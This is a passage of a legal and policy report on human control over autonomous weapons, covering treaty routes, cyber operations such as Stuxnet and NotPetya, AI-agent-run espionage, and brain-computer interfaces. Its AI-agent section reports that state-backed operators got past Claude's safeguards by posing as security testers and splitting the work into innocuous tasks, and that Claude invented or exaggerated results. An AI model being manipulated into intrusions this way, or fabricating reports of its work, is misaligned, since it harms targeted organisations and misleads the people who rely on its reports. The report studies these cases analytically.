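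The ICRC told the expert group that its own, fairly modest version of the duty, control over a weapon's effects, follows from existing rules that require attackers to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Denmark reached a similar result. It acknowledged that no explicit rule requires human judgement and control, but said that complying with distinction, proportionality and precautions always takes some human involvement.

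Israel accepts that the law applies but denies that it prescribes how armies must comply. It told the group that judgement and control are possible means of complying with the law, not a rule in themselves. This position goes too far on precautions, because Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, regulates how armies carry out attacks, including through duties to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks. Israel's position is stronger on individual targets, because those duties do not expressly require a person to choose or approve each one. Existing law can therefore support much of the control over effects that the ICRC seeks, but it gives much less support to a rule that a human must decide on every killing.

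Opponents of a treaty also like to say that existing law already covers the matter, because that implies no treaty is needed. When campaigners argue that a new rule is urgently needed, they make it easier for a government to reply that its present weapons break no existing one. A treaty can avoid this problem by restating existing law and adding new rules in separate articles, as Additional Protocol I did with custom. The articles on control over effects could expressly reaffirm existing law, and a ban on weapons that target people could be openly presented as new.

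A duty could also arise without a treaty, through customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Türkiye evidently had this in mind in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the word "must" in the text reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. It added that accepting this wording was not an admission that it was settled customary law. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can avoid being bound by it, and governments use such statements to build a record of objection. Ukraine, by contrast, described the legal review of new weapons as an emerging standard and hoped that adopting the paragraph on reviews would help the standard develop.

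The General Assembly's votes show how widely states share the concern, but they are poor evidence that a customary rule already exists. In October 2026 a resolution of the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called for negotiations on an instrument, and the ICRC counted 163 states supporting it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can show what states believe the law to be. But it found that a long series of resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not establish such a belief, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have met much less opposition, but most of the governments supporting them are asking for a rule to be written, which does not show that they believe one already exists.

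Mauri suggests that the principle of humanity in the Martens clause may bind states directly and require human deliberation. This reading would avoid some of these difficulties. The principle would not depend on uniform practice, so a disclaimer like Türkiye's would matter less. Lopsided votes in the General Assembly might also be evidence of the "public conscience" that the clause mentions.

The September text gives little support to this argument. It calls for control and human judgement in order to uphold the law, so a state could argue that a machine that complied well enough would need very little of either. Mauri defends deliberation for its own sake, but the group had just removed the reference to ethical considerations. Most lawyers also read the Martens clause more modestly. For now, the firmest legal basis for human control is the existing duties of people who plan or decide upon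 attacks.

### Treaty routes outside the CCW

Some observers and former military officials told reporters in November that governments should prepare to write a treaty elsewhere if they cannot get a binding protocol in Geneva. Human Rights Watch recommended a separate process as early as 2021.

States have two well-known ways to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. A group of willing states can negotiate one themselves, as Canada and others did with anti-personnel mines after the CCW produced only a weak protocol on them in 1996. The mine ban followed within about 18 months. Norway and its partners did the same with cluster munitions, and their convention was ready in 2008. Alternatively, governments can go through the General Assembly, which decides by vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the Assembly adopted the same text by a large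 majority a few days later. The 163 votes of October would be far more than enough to adopt a treaty there.

A treaty made in this way would probably lack the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The mine ban had wide influence without them, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since 2025 because they fear Russia. A rule on human control may be harder to spread by example, because outsiders can easily recognise a mine but can seldom tell whether a person approved a particular drone strike. This makes it difficult to shame a government that has not joined.

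A treaty negotiated outside the CCW, through the General Assembly, could include policing from the start and draw on human rights law without the argument over the phrase "applicable in armed conflict". The CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, but many objections to autonomous weapons concern police forces and borders. At a 2025 meeting covered by Reaching Critical Will, Malawi warned that algorithms in such weapons could drive killings based on skin colour, gender or race.

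Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, and Britain called the CCW uniquely suited to it. Their preference gives treaty supporters some leverage, because threatening to leave is most useful while opponents still want them to stay. Supporters also have a veto. In 2011 the United States and Russia backed a CCW protocol that would have regulated cluster munitions more loosely than the 2008 convention. Dozens of governments, many of them parties to that convention, refused because they thought a weak protocol would legitimise weapons they had already banned. If the group produces a weak instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, the states that asked for negotiations could block it in the same way, but they would have no stricter treaty to fall back on.

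## Cyber operations: human control without a physical weapon

Every treaty option open to governments would regulate weapons, but an army can get some of the same results with software. The commander who wanted to stop army trucks from supplying an enemy position might learn that the enemy schedules its deliveries on rented servers in a commercial data centre. A program that found and disabled the scheduling system could stop the trucks without a munition. Once released, the program might select the machine to disable on its own, much as an autonomous munition selects the truck to hit.

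### When a cyber operation is an attack

Human control has its firmest legal basis in the duties to verify a target, weigh civilian harm and cancel an unlawful strike, but these duties apply only to attacks. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. It is widely accepted that an act with violent effects qualifies, so using a program to make an aircraft crash is an attack even though nobody fires a weapon.

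The best-known test for whether a cyber operation is an attack comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of the law on cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia convened the experts behind it, partly in response to a major cyber incident there in 2007 (Jensen 2018, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*). An operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects. Disabling a computer counts only if repairing it requires replacing physical parts. The ICRC treats any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack.

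Governments disagree on whether a cyber operation must cause physical damage to count as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions. Six lean towards a physical test, twelve do not require physical damage, and six leave the matter open. Most states have not taken a position.

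Suppose the commander's program wipes the scheduling software but leaves the servers intact. Israel would not call this an attack, because it causes no physical damage. It would count cutting the power at a military airfield as an attack if that could be expected to make an aircraft crash. France would call the wiping an attack, because the system no longer provides its service and the enemy must act to restore it. The national statements collected in NATO CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* also show the limits of this broader view. Costa Rica counts encrypting files for ransom as an attack, but neither Costa Rica nor Germany counts breaking into a network and copying data.

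Israel argues that electronic warfare, propaganda and economic sanctions have never counted as attacks, although they can do great harm. This argument is reasonable for jamming, which ends when the jammer is switched off, but weaker for wiped software, which the victim has to rebuild. The French test makes roughly the same distinction.

The outcome of this dispute determines what the commander owes the data centre's other customers, who might include a clinic. If the operation is an attack, the commander must weigh the foreseeable harm to them. If it is not, the commander must still take "constant care" to spare civilians, but that duty doesn't require a person to make any specific decision. Even the physical test covers foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of intensive-care patients when a hospital loses power. States also disagree about whether data, such as the clinic's records,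 is an "object" that the law protects. Biggio and Kastelic count seven states that say it is, two that say it is not and two that want further study.

### Whether the CCW characterisation covers code

The characterisation in paragraph 25 covers lethal combinations of weapons and technological components. Software inside a drone is plainly such a component. A program that works alone would be covered only if it were itself a weapon, and lawyers disagree about whether malware can be one.

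One argument for including it is that the Chair said coverage depends on capability, and a program that can shut down a hospital's electricity can kill. Under subparagraph (b), such a program would remain covered even if its user aimed it only at delivery schedules. But the same argument would cover a great deal of ordinary malware, and nothing suggests that the governments meant to include that.

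The history of the talks supports the opposite view. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a book from the NATO centre, write that the group had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. The group had discussed hacking mainly as a danger to physical weapons. The draft of December 2025 said that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", which might have supported a reading that included code. In den Bosch removed the reference to technology on 3 September, explaining that some rules concern specific weapons and are irrelevant elsewhere. The removal does not put cyber operations outside IHL.

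The American directive on autonomy in weapons expressly excludes cyber systems. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) reports that people familiar with the drafting called this a practical decision, because including cyber would have delayed an urgent policy. It also found almost no overlap between the diplomats working on the two subjects. The UN's expert groups on cyber security met behind closed doors, with 15 to 25 states, and did not discuss meaningful human control. Their successor, the permanent Global Mechanism, began work in 2026. Its mandate lets it consider new binding obligations, so it could take up software that acts alone if the CCW does not.

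### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a self-spreading program or "worm" discovered in 2010, shows how much a cyber weapon's makers can decide in advance. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. People had to help it into the plant's systems, but it then worked without instructions from its makers. Liivoja and Väljataga call it arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, though older guns such as the Phalanx also meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

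All three critical functions are recognisable in Stuxnet. It identified its target by comparing the industrial equipment attached to a computer with a stored profile, and selected only installations that matched. It engaged by changing the speed of the centrifuges while showing the plant's staff normal readings. The profile was far more precise than one based on the size, shape and heat of a truck, because hardly any other site in the world had the same arrangement of machines.

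Stuxnet's developers set limits on its spread, including a date in June 2012 after which it would stop. It still infected about 100,000 computers by the autumn of 2010, many of them outside Iran. Nobody had chosen those computers as targets, and the worm did not sabotage the equipment they controlled, but their owners had to find and remove it.

If control means control over a weapon's effects, Stuxnet's developers controlled the damage well but did not control the spread well. International humanitarian law may not have applied, since there was no acknowledged armed conflict. If it had applied, the destruction of the centrifuges would have made the operation an attack under either test, but the infections elsewhere would probably not have counted as attacks.

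NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, had no such profile. The United States and Britain attribute it to the Russian military. It made computers unusable wherever it could reach them, including those of the Danish shipping company Maersk, and an American estimate put the damage at about 10 billion dollars. Biggio and Kastelic explain that a wiper which spreads uncontrollably through civilian and military data is an indiscriminate attack if it is an attack at all. It might not be an attack under a strict physical test, since many of the victims could reinstall their software. The law could therefore impose fewer duties on the use of NotPetya, whose effects were almost entirely outside human control, than on the use of the carefully planned worm.

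### What replaces the usual limits

The rolling text sets limits on targets, area, duration and engagements, and calls for a means of deactivation. These measures were written for machines that move through physical space, and some apply to cyber operations better than others.

The ICRC's proposed restriction to military objectives by nature would rule out most cyber operations. A tank is recognisably military, but armies use the same commercial servers and industrial controllers as everyone else. The scheduling system, like the requisitioned lorry, is a military objective because of its use. Only software in equipment such as radars or missile launchers would clearly be a military objective by nature.

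In a cyber operation, the nearest substitute for a limit on area is a list of network addresses, a single organisation's systems or a technical profile like Stuxnet's. These restrict where a program acts but not where the harm falls. A warhead's blast has a limited radius, but a server in the enemy's capital may process a pharmacy's orders in another country. The commander therefore has to know who depends on a machine. Aerial reconnaissance cannot show this, and finding out usually requires breaking into the network first. An isolated network is the closest equivalent to an empty desert, but people can carry programs in and out of it on laptops and memory sticks.

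Duration is the easiest limit to apply to cyber operations, because a program can carry an expiry date. But the date depends on the infected computer's clock, which may be wrong, and expiry stops the spread without undoing the harm. Stuxnet's date allowed it about three years, compared with two hours for the munition. Even two hours is long for a worm, which can spread around the world in much less time.

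A limit on engagements needs rewriting for anything that copies itself. Suppose each copy may infect three more computers and then stops. That sounds strict, but the copies multiply:

- After three rounds there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 infected computers.
- After ten rounds there are 88,573.

A limit on each copy therefore does not limit the operation. The commander would need a counter that every copy inherits, so that the third generation cannot copy itself. The 40 computers would then be the actual maximum, provided the counter works and nobody alters the program.

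Deactivation is the hardest limit to apply to cyber operations. A stop signal needs a connection, which an isolated network lacks, so the problem is the same as with a jammed link. Developers could make the program shut down whenever it loses contact, but the enemy could then disable it by blocking the connection. Deactivation also cannot recall the code. A munition that destroys itself leaves scrap, but anyone who finds a copy of a worm can study and reuse it, and none of the measures in the rolling text addresses that.

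Software offers one form of control that explosives lack, the ability to undo the damage. The commander's program could encrypt the delivery schedules instead of deleting them and keep the key, so that the clinic could recover its records if the program hit the wrong server. France would still call this an attack, but the expected harm would be smaller.

Almost all of these limits have to be written into the program before its release. Liivoja and Väljataga conclude that responsibility for precautions shifts from the operator to developers, commanders and others who act long before the program runs. They also point out that offensive cyber tools are usually built for a single operation. The legal review of the weapon and the assessment of the attack, which are years apart for the munition, can therefore be one task, done by reviewers who know the actual target. This advantage depends on records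 of how the program was designed, so the expert group's late removal of traceability and of references to design matters even more for code than for drones.

### Defence that strikes back

Automated defence is harder to control than a planned attack, because nobody knows in advance who the opponent will be. Network defences already detect and block intrusions faster than a person can follow. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a contest in which machines found and repaired flaws in their own software within seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' software.

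A system that blocks intruders on its own network resembles a ship's gun shooting down a missile, and raises few objections. Objections arise mainly when the system acts on someone else's computers. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, alleged that a National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind might include an automatic counterstrike against the source of an attack, and warned that a mistake could start a war.

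The comparison with the ship's gun fails here. The gun fires at an incoming missile, which is military by nature and on its way to do harm. A cyber counterstrike hits the computer that the attack seems to come from, which is commonly one that the attacker has taken over. If that computer belongs to a hospital, an automatic counterstrike hits the hospital.

A person would also have to answer the legal questions that the defending software raises. Liivoja and Väljataga stress that such a system may have to work both inside and outside armed conflict, and whether or not a right of self-defence exists. In peacetime, a state that disables a computer abroad may violate another state's sovereignty, even if it does so by accident. A state may respond to an unlawful act with countermeasures, but only against the state responsible, and tracing an attack to a state usually takes investigators days or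 weeks.

Speed is a good reason to automate blocking but not counterstrikes, because once the defender has cut off an infected machine, the urgent danger has usually passed and a person can take time to find out who was behind the attack. An automated counterstrike might be justified if a continuing attack threatened lives and only action at its source would stop it. Officials could define that case in advance, including which systems the software may touch and how it may affect them. Without such limits, approving the system once would let the software make every later decision about whom to attack.

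### Operations run by AI agents

Stuxnet's developers set the conditions under which it would act before they released it. An AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal, which makes its behaviour much harder to review in advance. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

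Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The people chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and decided what data to take. The time they spent was short:

| Stage | Claude's work | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
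| Searching a database and extracting data | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Because the campaign copied data, it would not have been an attack under IHL even in wartime. But the same arrangement could be used for sabotage, and on paper the human control would look fairly strong. A person chose each organisation and approved each serious step, which is more than the commander does after launching the munition. The review also lasted longer than the 20 seconds alleged for Lavender.

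The human review was weak because the operators relied on findings that Claude had written, and Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down. More reliable models would remove this practical reason for checking, and only a legal duty would then make operators do it.

A third party could also switch the agent off, a form of control that the munition lacks. The operators deceived Claude by posing as security testers and splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks, but Anthropic noticed the activity and banned their accounts. If an army ran a model on its own computers, the developer could not cut off its access in this way.

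Other groups have since worked in similar ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations (CyberScoop, 2026). In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users differed from the others more in how they organised the AI's work than in technical skill.

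Whether a person has chosen the target depends on how broadly "target" is defined. The spies chose an organisation, and Claude chose the databases and accounts inside it. If the commander named the data centre and left an agent to find the scheduling system, the choice would be closer to picking a village than to picking a truck. Subparagraph (a) of paragraph 25 excludes systems whose users have determined the "specific target", which would exclude far too much code if naming an organisation were enough. A rule for networks would have to require a person to approve the particular system and the effect on it, with evidence of who else depends on that system.

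## Brain-computer interfaces and enhanced soldiers

A person who approves a target that an AI agent has found must look at the evidence, decide, and then click, type or speak. A brain-computer interface (BCI) could replace the click by turning brain signals into commands, and some developers hope to speed up the earlier steps by sending information straight to the brain. A weapon connected to a brain might fire because of a signal that its user never meant to send, whereas even an operator who approves strikes without looking presses the button on purpose.

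### How brain signals become commands

Nerve cells produce small electrical signals. Electrodes pick up these signals, and software called a decoder matches patterns in them to commands such as "climb" or "turn left". The most common method is electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. It requires no surgery, but the skull weakens the signals and muscle activity interferes with them. Electrodes that surgeons place on or inside the brain record much clearer signals, and some newer implants reach the brain through a blood vessel.

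*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) compares two ways of firing a weapon with a brain-computer interface. In both, a soldier remotely operates a ground vehicle that carries a machine gun and a camera.

With an active BCI, the soldier fires the gun by a deliberate mental command. The soldier looks around through the camera, finds a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. The decoder recognises the signals that accompany this imagined movement, and the gun fires.

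With a reactive BCI, the soldier watches pictures of the vehicle's surroundings that change every 200 to 500 milliseconds. When a picture shows a target, the soldier's brain responds within about 250 to 500 milliseconds, and the decoder treats that response as an order to fire. In Koecke's account, this happens before the soldier is aware of having seen the target. Neuroscientists disagree about the timing, and some regard one such response, the P300, as a sign that a person has just become aware of something. Either way, the response comes before any decision about whether to shoot.

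Passive BCIs monitor states such as fatigue and stress but give no commands. Two-way devices also stimulate the brain. Gielas, who studies military neurotechnology, gives the example of an artificial arm that lets its user feel how firmly it is gripping.

### What exists in 2026

In late September 2026, an operator in Manchester flew three small commercial drones with an EEG headband and no joystick, screen or voice link. The start-up behind the headband, NeuroDoctrine, claims 98 per cent accuracy, a delay of under 300 milliseconds and more than 500 systems per operator. According to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026), NeuroDoctrine has published no test data for any of these figures, and calibrating the headband for a new user takes about six hours.

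Even at 98 per cent accuracy, the decoder would misread one command in 50, or about one every eight minutes if the operator sent a command every ten seconds. Such an error hardly matters if a drone turns left instead of right, but it matters a great deal if one of the commands is "fire".

Governments are working on similar devices but publish little about them. In February 2026 the Israeli official Alona Barnea told a conference in Tel Aviv that Israel wanted commanders to direct drones by eye movements, gestures or brain activity alone, without taking their hands off their weapons, according to Semana's *De la ciencia ficción al combate real*. In 2018 DARPA announced a programme called N3 to build a two-way BCI for healthy service members that would not require surgery. One of its teams, at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in July 2023 that it had begun tests on people. DARPA now lists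 the programme as complete, but Perfil's *El plan secreto del Pentágono para conectar el cerebro de soldados* found no public results since then and no confirmation that the armed forces had adopted the technology.

| Device | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active implant | Lets patients control computers | Trials with patients |
| Active headband | Steers drones | Company demonstration |
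| Reactive cap | Marks pictures for a person to check | Field trials by 2012 |
| Passive headphones | Monitor a wearer's attention | US Air Force study |
| Two-way device for soldiers | Would also send data to the brain | Research; no public results |
| Reactive device that fires a weapon | Would turn recognition into a shot | Proposed only |

Developers are also improving ordinary controls, which may solve some of the same problems sooner. In July 2026, BAE Systems presented a helmet display meant to help one fighter pilot command several drones (Sampson, 2026, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*).

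### What the tests measured

The best-known trial of a reactive device tested a threat-detection system rather than a weapon. DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System combined a wide-angle camera, software that picked out possible threats, and an EEG cap that recorded a person's brain responses to the images. Its developers tested it in desert, tropical and open terrain. The camera and software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour, according to *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012). When a person wore the cap, false alarms fell to five an hour, out of 2,304 events an hour, and the system recognised 91 per cent of targets. MIT Technology Review describes this as a fall in the false-alarm rate from 35 to 0.2 per cent, and adds that the participant was reviewing recorded footage.

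This was a great improvement on software working alone. A weapon would have to be compared instead with a person who watches the same pictures and presses a button. The system also only marked pictures for someone to look at again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering*, so a false alarm took a few seconds of attention. If a gun had fired at every alarm, five false alarms an hour would have led to 60 bursts at the wrong thing in a 12-hour watch. If one real attacker had approached each hour, only about 15 per cent of the bursts would have been aimed at an attacker (0.91 out of 5.91 an hour).

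Koecke cites a 2017 US Army study that came closer to a shooting decision than an earlier study, in which participants did well but only had to notice whether a combatant was in the picture. In the 2017 study, participants had to respond to pictures of people carrying a gun and withhold a response to pictures of people without one. The median error rate was between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up.

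These rates would be dangerous wherever armed people are rare, for the same reason that the detector searching for military vehicles was wrong about five times in six. If 10 people in 1,000 carried guns and the device erred equally often with armed and unarmed people, a 5 per cent error rate would mean that about five in six of the people it identified as armed were unarmed. At 12 per cent, only about 7 per cent of the people it identified would be armed.

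The law also requires a harder judgment than telling armed people from unarmed ones. Koecke borrows an example from Noel Sharkey, in which soldiers see a man without a uniform fire a rifle near them. He has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. The rifle would evoke the same response in the soldiers' brains whether he was shooting at the wolf or at them.

### Koecke's case against reactive weapons

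Koecke concludes that a reactive BCI that fires a gun is unlawful even if it performs well in tests. The argument has seven steps:

1. A BCI that fires a gun belongs to a new means of warfare, so a state must carry out a legal review of it.
2. The reviewers must ask whether the weapon, in normal use, allows its user to comply with distinction and proportionality.
3. An active BCI does, because its user decides to fire just as the user of an ordinary remote control does.
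4. A reactive BCI fires before its user can decide, so the user cannot foresee, guide or stop a particular shot.
5. Good test results cannot make up for this. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and they have an obvious precaution available, which is to let the same person decide consciously.
6. Meaningful human control therefore requires the user to be able to supervise and veto the brain's response, which is impossible when the response itself triggers the shot.
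7. A reactive BCI therefore violates distinction and proportionality in its normal use, and is unlawful from the outset.

The duty to review a BCI-controlled gun is the least controversial step. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016), in *Soldier 2.0*, likewise treat an interface for operating armed drones as part of a weapon system. Koecke's reason is more doubtful, because it makes the soldier part of the weapon system too. Koecke points out that an enemy can fire a captured rifle but cannot use a captured BCI-controlled gun without its operator's brain. The same is true of a pistol that unlocks only with its owner's fingerprint, and nobody would call the owner part of the pistol. Reviewers can examine the device, its decoder and how people respond to it without classifying the soldier as part of the weapon.

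Koecke may be too generous to active devices. Imagining a movement differs from intending it, and a soldier who is wondering whether to fire might produce a signal close to the one for firing. An ordinary remote control does not have this problem, because the soldier must press a button to fire. An active BCI would need a separate safeguard, such as a physical switch that the soldier must hold down for the gun to respond to mental commands.

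Reactive devices do not always bypass the user's decision. Some computers for paralysed people flash letters on a screen, and the user picks one by concentrating on it. The computer finds the letter whose flash evoked the strongest brain response. This is a reactive BCI in the usual technical sense, yet the user has chosen the letter deliberately. Koecke acknowledges that dividing devices into active and reactive is a simplification and that researchers are combining the two. A legal rule should therefore depend on whether the person deliberately chose the attack, whichever signal the electrodes read.

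### Reflexes and vetoes

A defender of reactive weapons could reply that soldiers often fire without conscious deliberation. Armies drill them to return fire at once, and the law does not treat every such shot as unlawful. Koecke accepts much of this. The lawyer Gregor Noll argues that judging proportionality requires inner argument in words, and Koecke answers that soldiers in the heat of combat do not reason that way either.

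Training teaches a soldier to shoot in response to particular threats, and to hold fire when the figure turns out to be a child. The soldier also has to move a finger, and can sometimes stop the movement. With a reactive BCI, noticing the figure sets off the shot. Soldiers can't easily learn not to notice a child with a toy rifle, because they have to notice the child to see that the rifle is a toy.

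Suppose an operator with a reactive headset is watching the camera feed from the commander's loitering munition, and a lorry of the right length appears. The operator's brain responds to the match within half a second, and the headset orders the strike before the operator has looked long enough to see that there are children in the back.

Whether a later veto could solve the problem depends on the weapon. Nobody can recall a bullet, so Koecke's conclusion is hard to avoid for a machine gun. A missile that flies for ten seconds, or a munition that can break off its dive, leaves the operator time to cancel an attack that a brain response started. The operator would then supervise the attack much as a ship's crew supervises an automatic gun. Designers could make a machine gun wait a second after each brain response, but an operator can give a deliberate command in about that time, so the delay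 would remove most of the speed advantage.

Gielas describes experiments that use the brain's automatic response to seeing a mistake to correct robots and AI systems. This response might cancel a wrong shot faster than a person could. But it would be as involuntary as the brain signal that triggered the shot, so it could reduce errors without giving the soldier more control.

Koecke's argument against relying on tests assumes that a reactive device can never follow the law better than the same person deciding consciously. This seems likely, because the person has less time and less information. But Koecke allows that a fully autonomous gun might outperform people, which leads to the odd result that a gun that fired on its own sensors could pass a legal review while one that used a human brain as a sensor would fail.

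The insistence on a veto also depends on a disputed requirement in Kwik's scheme of human control, that the user have a live link through which they can abort an attack. Koecke finds that a reactive device fails only this requirement. It can meet the requirements of awareness and of choosing a suitable weapon, because its user can learn from simulations when their responses are reliable and can decide not to switch it on.

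The claim that reactive devices are "unlawful from the outset" goes too far, because an army could aim a reactive gun only at unmanned drones over an empty sea, where its errors would endanger nobody. Koecke concedes that the duty of constant care could apply to each attack instead of to the weapon itself. A state could then develop and buy reactive devices but would have to restrict their use. Even on that reading, the argument rules out using them among people whose status is in doubt, where armies would most want help telling fighters from civilians.

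### Keeping pace with machines

Other writers hope that BCIs will preserve human control. Several air forces are developing "loyal wingmen", armed drones that fly beside a crewed fighter. The US Air Force has envisaged up to five for each jet, with the pilot giving them general instructions instead of flying them. Because the pilot is nearby, the radio link is harder to jam than a satellite connection, and the pilot can step in a few seconds sooner. But a pilot in combat may have no time to check what five drones propose. Researchers at the RAND Corporation suggested in 2020 that BCIs might become the only way for people to stay effectively involved in such decisions.

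In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark considers enhancement a serious option for keeping human control when machines become too fast for people. The alternatives are to give up control, which is ethically unacceptable, or to slow the machines down, which armies will resist while an enemy speeds up. Nerve signals in the brain are faster than hand movements, so a pilot with a brain-computer interface might cancel a strike on a misidentified airliner in time.

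Enemark nevertheless rejects what he calls cyborg-drone warfare, for two reasons. First, an enemy might not treat a captured pilot with an implant as harmless. Second, a useful device would have to send the drones' data into the pilot's brain as well as read commands from it. The pilot might then stop experiencing the AI's proposals as separate from their own thoughts, and the idea of overriding them would no longer make sense. Enemark borrows a comparison from the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who liken such a soldier to a minotaur, a human body that follows a non-human head.

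This warning is speculative, since no known device sends targeting data to a soldier's brain, but it fits the evidence on automation bias. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* cites a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 per cent of the time. The West Point cadets, who could check the advice against a picture, followed wrong advice far less often. That difference supports Enemark's concern, because a proposal that felt like the pilot's own thought would be harder to check.

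The hope is also weak for a simpler reason, which is that sending the command is rarely the slowest step. Suppose each of five drones proposes a target every ten seconds, which gives the pilot two seconds for each proposal. If pressing a button takes half a second, a BCI that sent the command instantly would raise the time for looking from one and a half seconds to two, the same time the operator took in the case of the empty approval. A faster command would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, because the crew lacked the wider air picture.

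Passive devices could help more, because they show when a person is no longer fit to decide. Gielas suggests that a system could detect mental overload in one soldier and pass the decision to another who is under less stress. The same sensors could just as easily reduce human control. Enemark reports that engineers working on Tempest, a fighter jet for the Royal Air Force, have considered monitoring the pilot's brain signals and letting the AI take over if the pilot became overwhelmed or unconscious. It makes sense for the AI to take over flying the aircraft, but it should hold fire until a competent person is available.

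### Consent, the body and mental privacy

Soldiers who use these devices also have rights against their own armies. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner explain that a state may interfere with a soldier's privacy, which includes control over the soldier's own body, if the law provides for it and the measure is necessary and proportionate for a purpose such as national security. It may never subject soldiers to inhuman treatment, or to medical experiments without their free consent. An army therefore has more power to order a soldier to wear an approved headband than an experimental one, and an order to undergo brain surgery would be the hardest to defend.

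People who must obey orders cannot easily give free consent. In 2003 the Australian military sent home about forty service personnel who had refused an anthrax vaccine on their way to the Middle East, and some other countries have punished soldiers for refusing. A US Air Force consent form stated that taking the amphetamine Dexedrine was voluntary, but that pilots who refused it could be grounded. A soldier who declined a brain-computer interface might likewise lose a posting or a promotion, even if no one had ordered them to accept it.

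Kamienski describes devices that read brain activity, detect anxiety or overload, and stimulate the brain to correct it, without the user fully knowing when or how. Doctors already use implants of this type to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and some patients with brain stimulators have said they felt like an "electric doll". A soldier can agree to wear such a device but cannot judge each adjustment it makes, so better consent forms would not solve every problem.

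A device that reads brain signals may reveal more than the user's commands. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that scientists worry AI may learn to monitor soldiers' mental states, or even their inner speech, faster than armies learn to protect the data. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner note that an implant that records continuously would also record a soldier's family life. They regard the inner side of freedom of thought as absolute, so a state could not use military need to justify interfering with it. A drug or implant that prevented soldiers from making their own moral judgements might breach that freedom even if it made them behave better.

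This protection conflicts with the need for records. Gielas points out that logs of stress and mental load could show whether a disputed shot was deliberate, and investigators might need the raw signals to find out whether the decoder misread them. An army could reduce the conflict by keeping only the few seconds of data around each weapon command, sealed until an investigation. Even these could expose what a soldier felt while firing, and soldiers normally have a right not to incriminate themselves. Courts usually admit helmet camera video as evidence, but it is much less clear that they should admit brain signals.

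When soldiers leave the armed forces, it may be unclear who owns their implants. Patients generally own their pacemakers, but an army might claim a military BCI as its equipment. Because the brain adapts to an implant, removing it could damage the nervous system, and losing an ability that has become part of someone's identity could cause psychological harm. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think that forced removal could violate bodily integrity and, in severe cases, amount to inhuman treatment. An army should at least replace a military device with a civilian one with similar functions. Someone who keeps an implant may still face problems at work. For example, an employer could lawfully deny access to secret documents to a person with a recording device in their eye.

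### Surrender, capture and attacks on implants

Patrick Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney have suggested treating all soldiers, enhanced or not, as weapons. Harrison Dinniss, Kleffner and Koecke reject this because weapons are instruments that people use. A gun fixed to a soldier's hand would be a weapon, but the soldier would still be a person with the rights of a combatant. An implant also does not make a healthy soldier any more of a lawful target, since the enemy may attack that soldier with or without it.

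A brain implant can affect a soldier's legal protection after the soldier stops fighting, because the law protects surrendering, captured and wounded soldiers only as long as they abstain from hostile acts. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, imagine a captured soldier whose implant may still be sending pictures to headquarters, or may still be able to call in a drone strike. Soldiers cannot put down an implant as they would a rifle. If enemies suspected every prisoner of having an active implant, they might stop taking prisoners.

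Lubell and Al-Khateeb propose that implants should have an off switch that the soldier controls. A soldier who surrendered would declare the implant and show that it was no longer usable as a weapon. Captors would need a way to confirm this, such as checking that the implant was not transmitting, which they could do without reading its data. A soldier who faked the shutdown in order to kill would commit perfidy, the crime of abusing an enemy's trust in legal protection.

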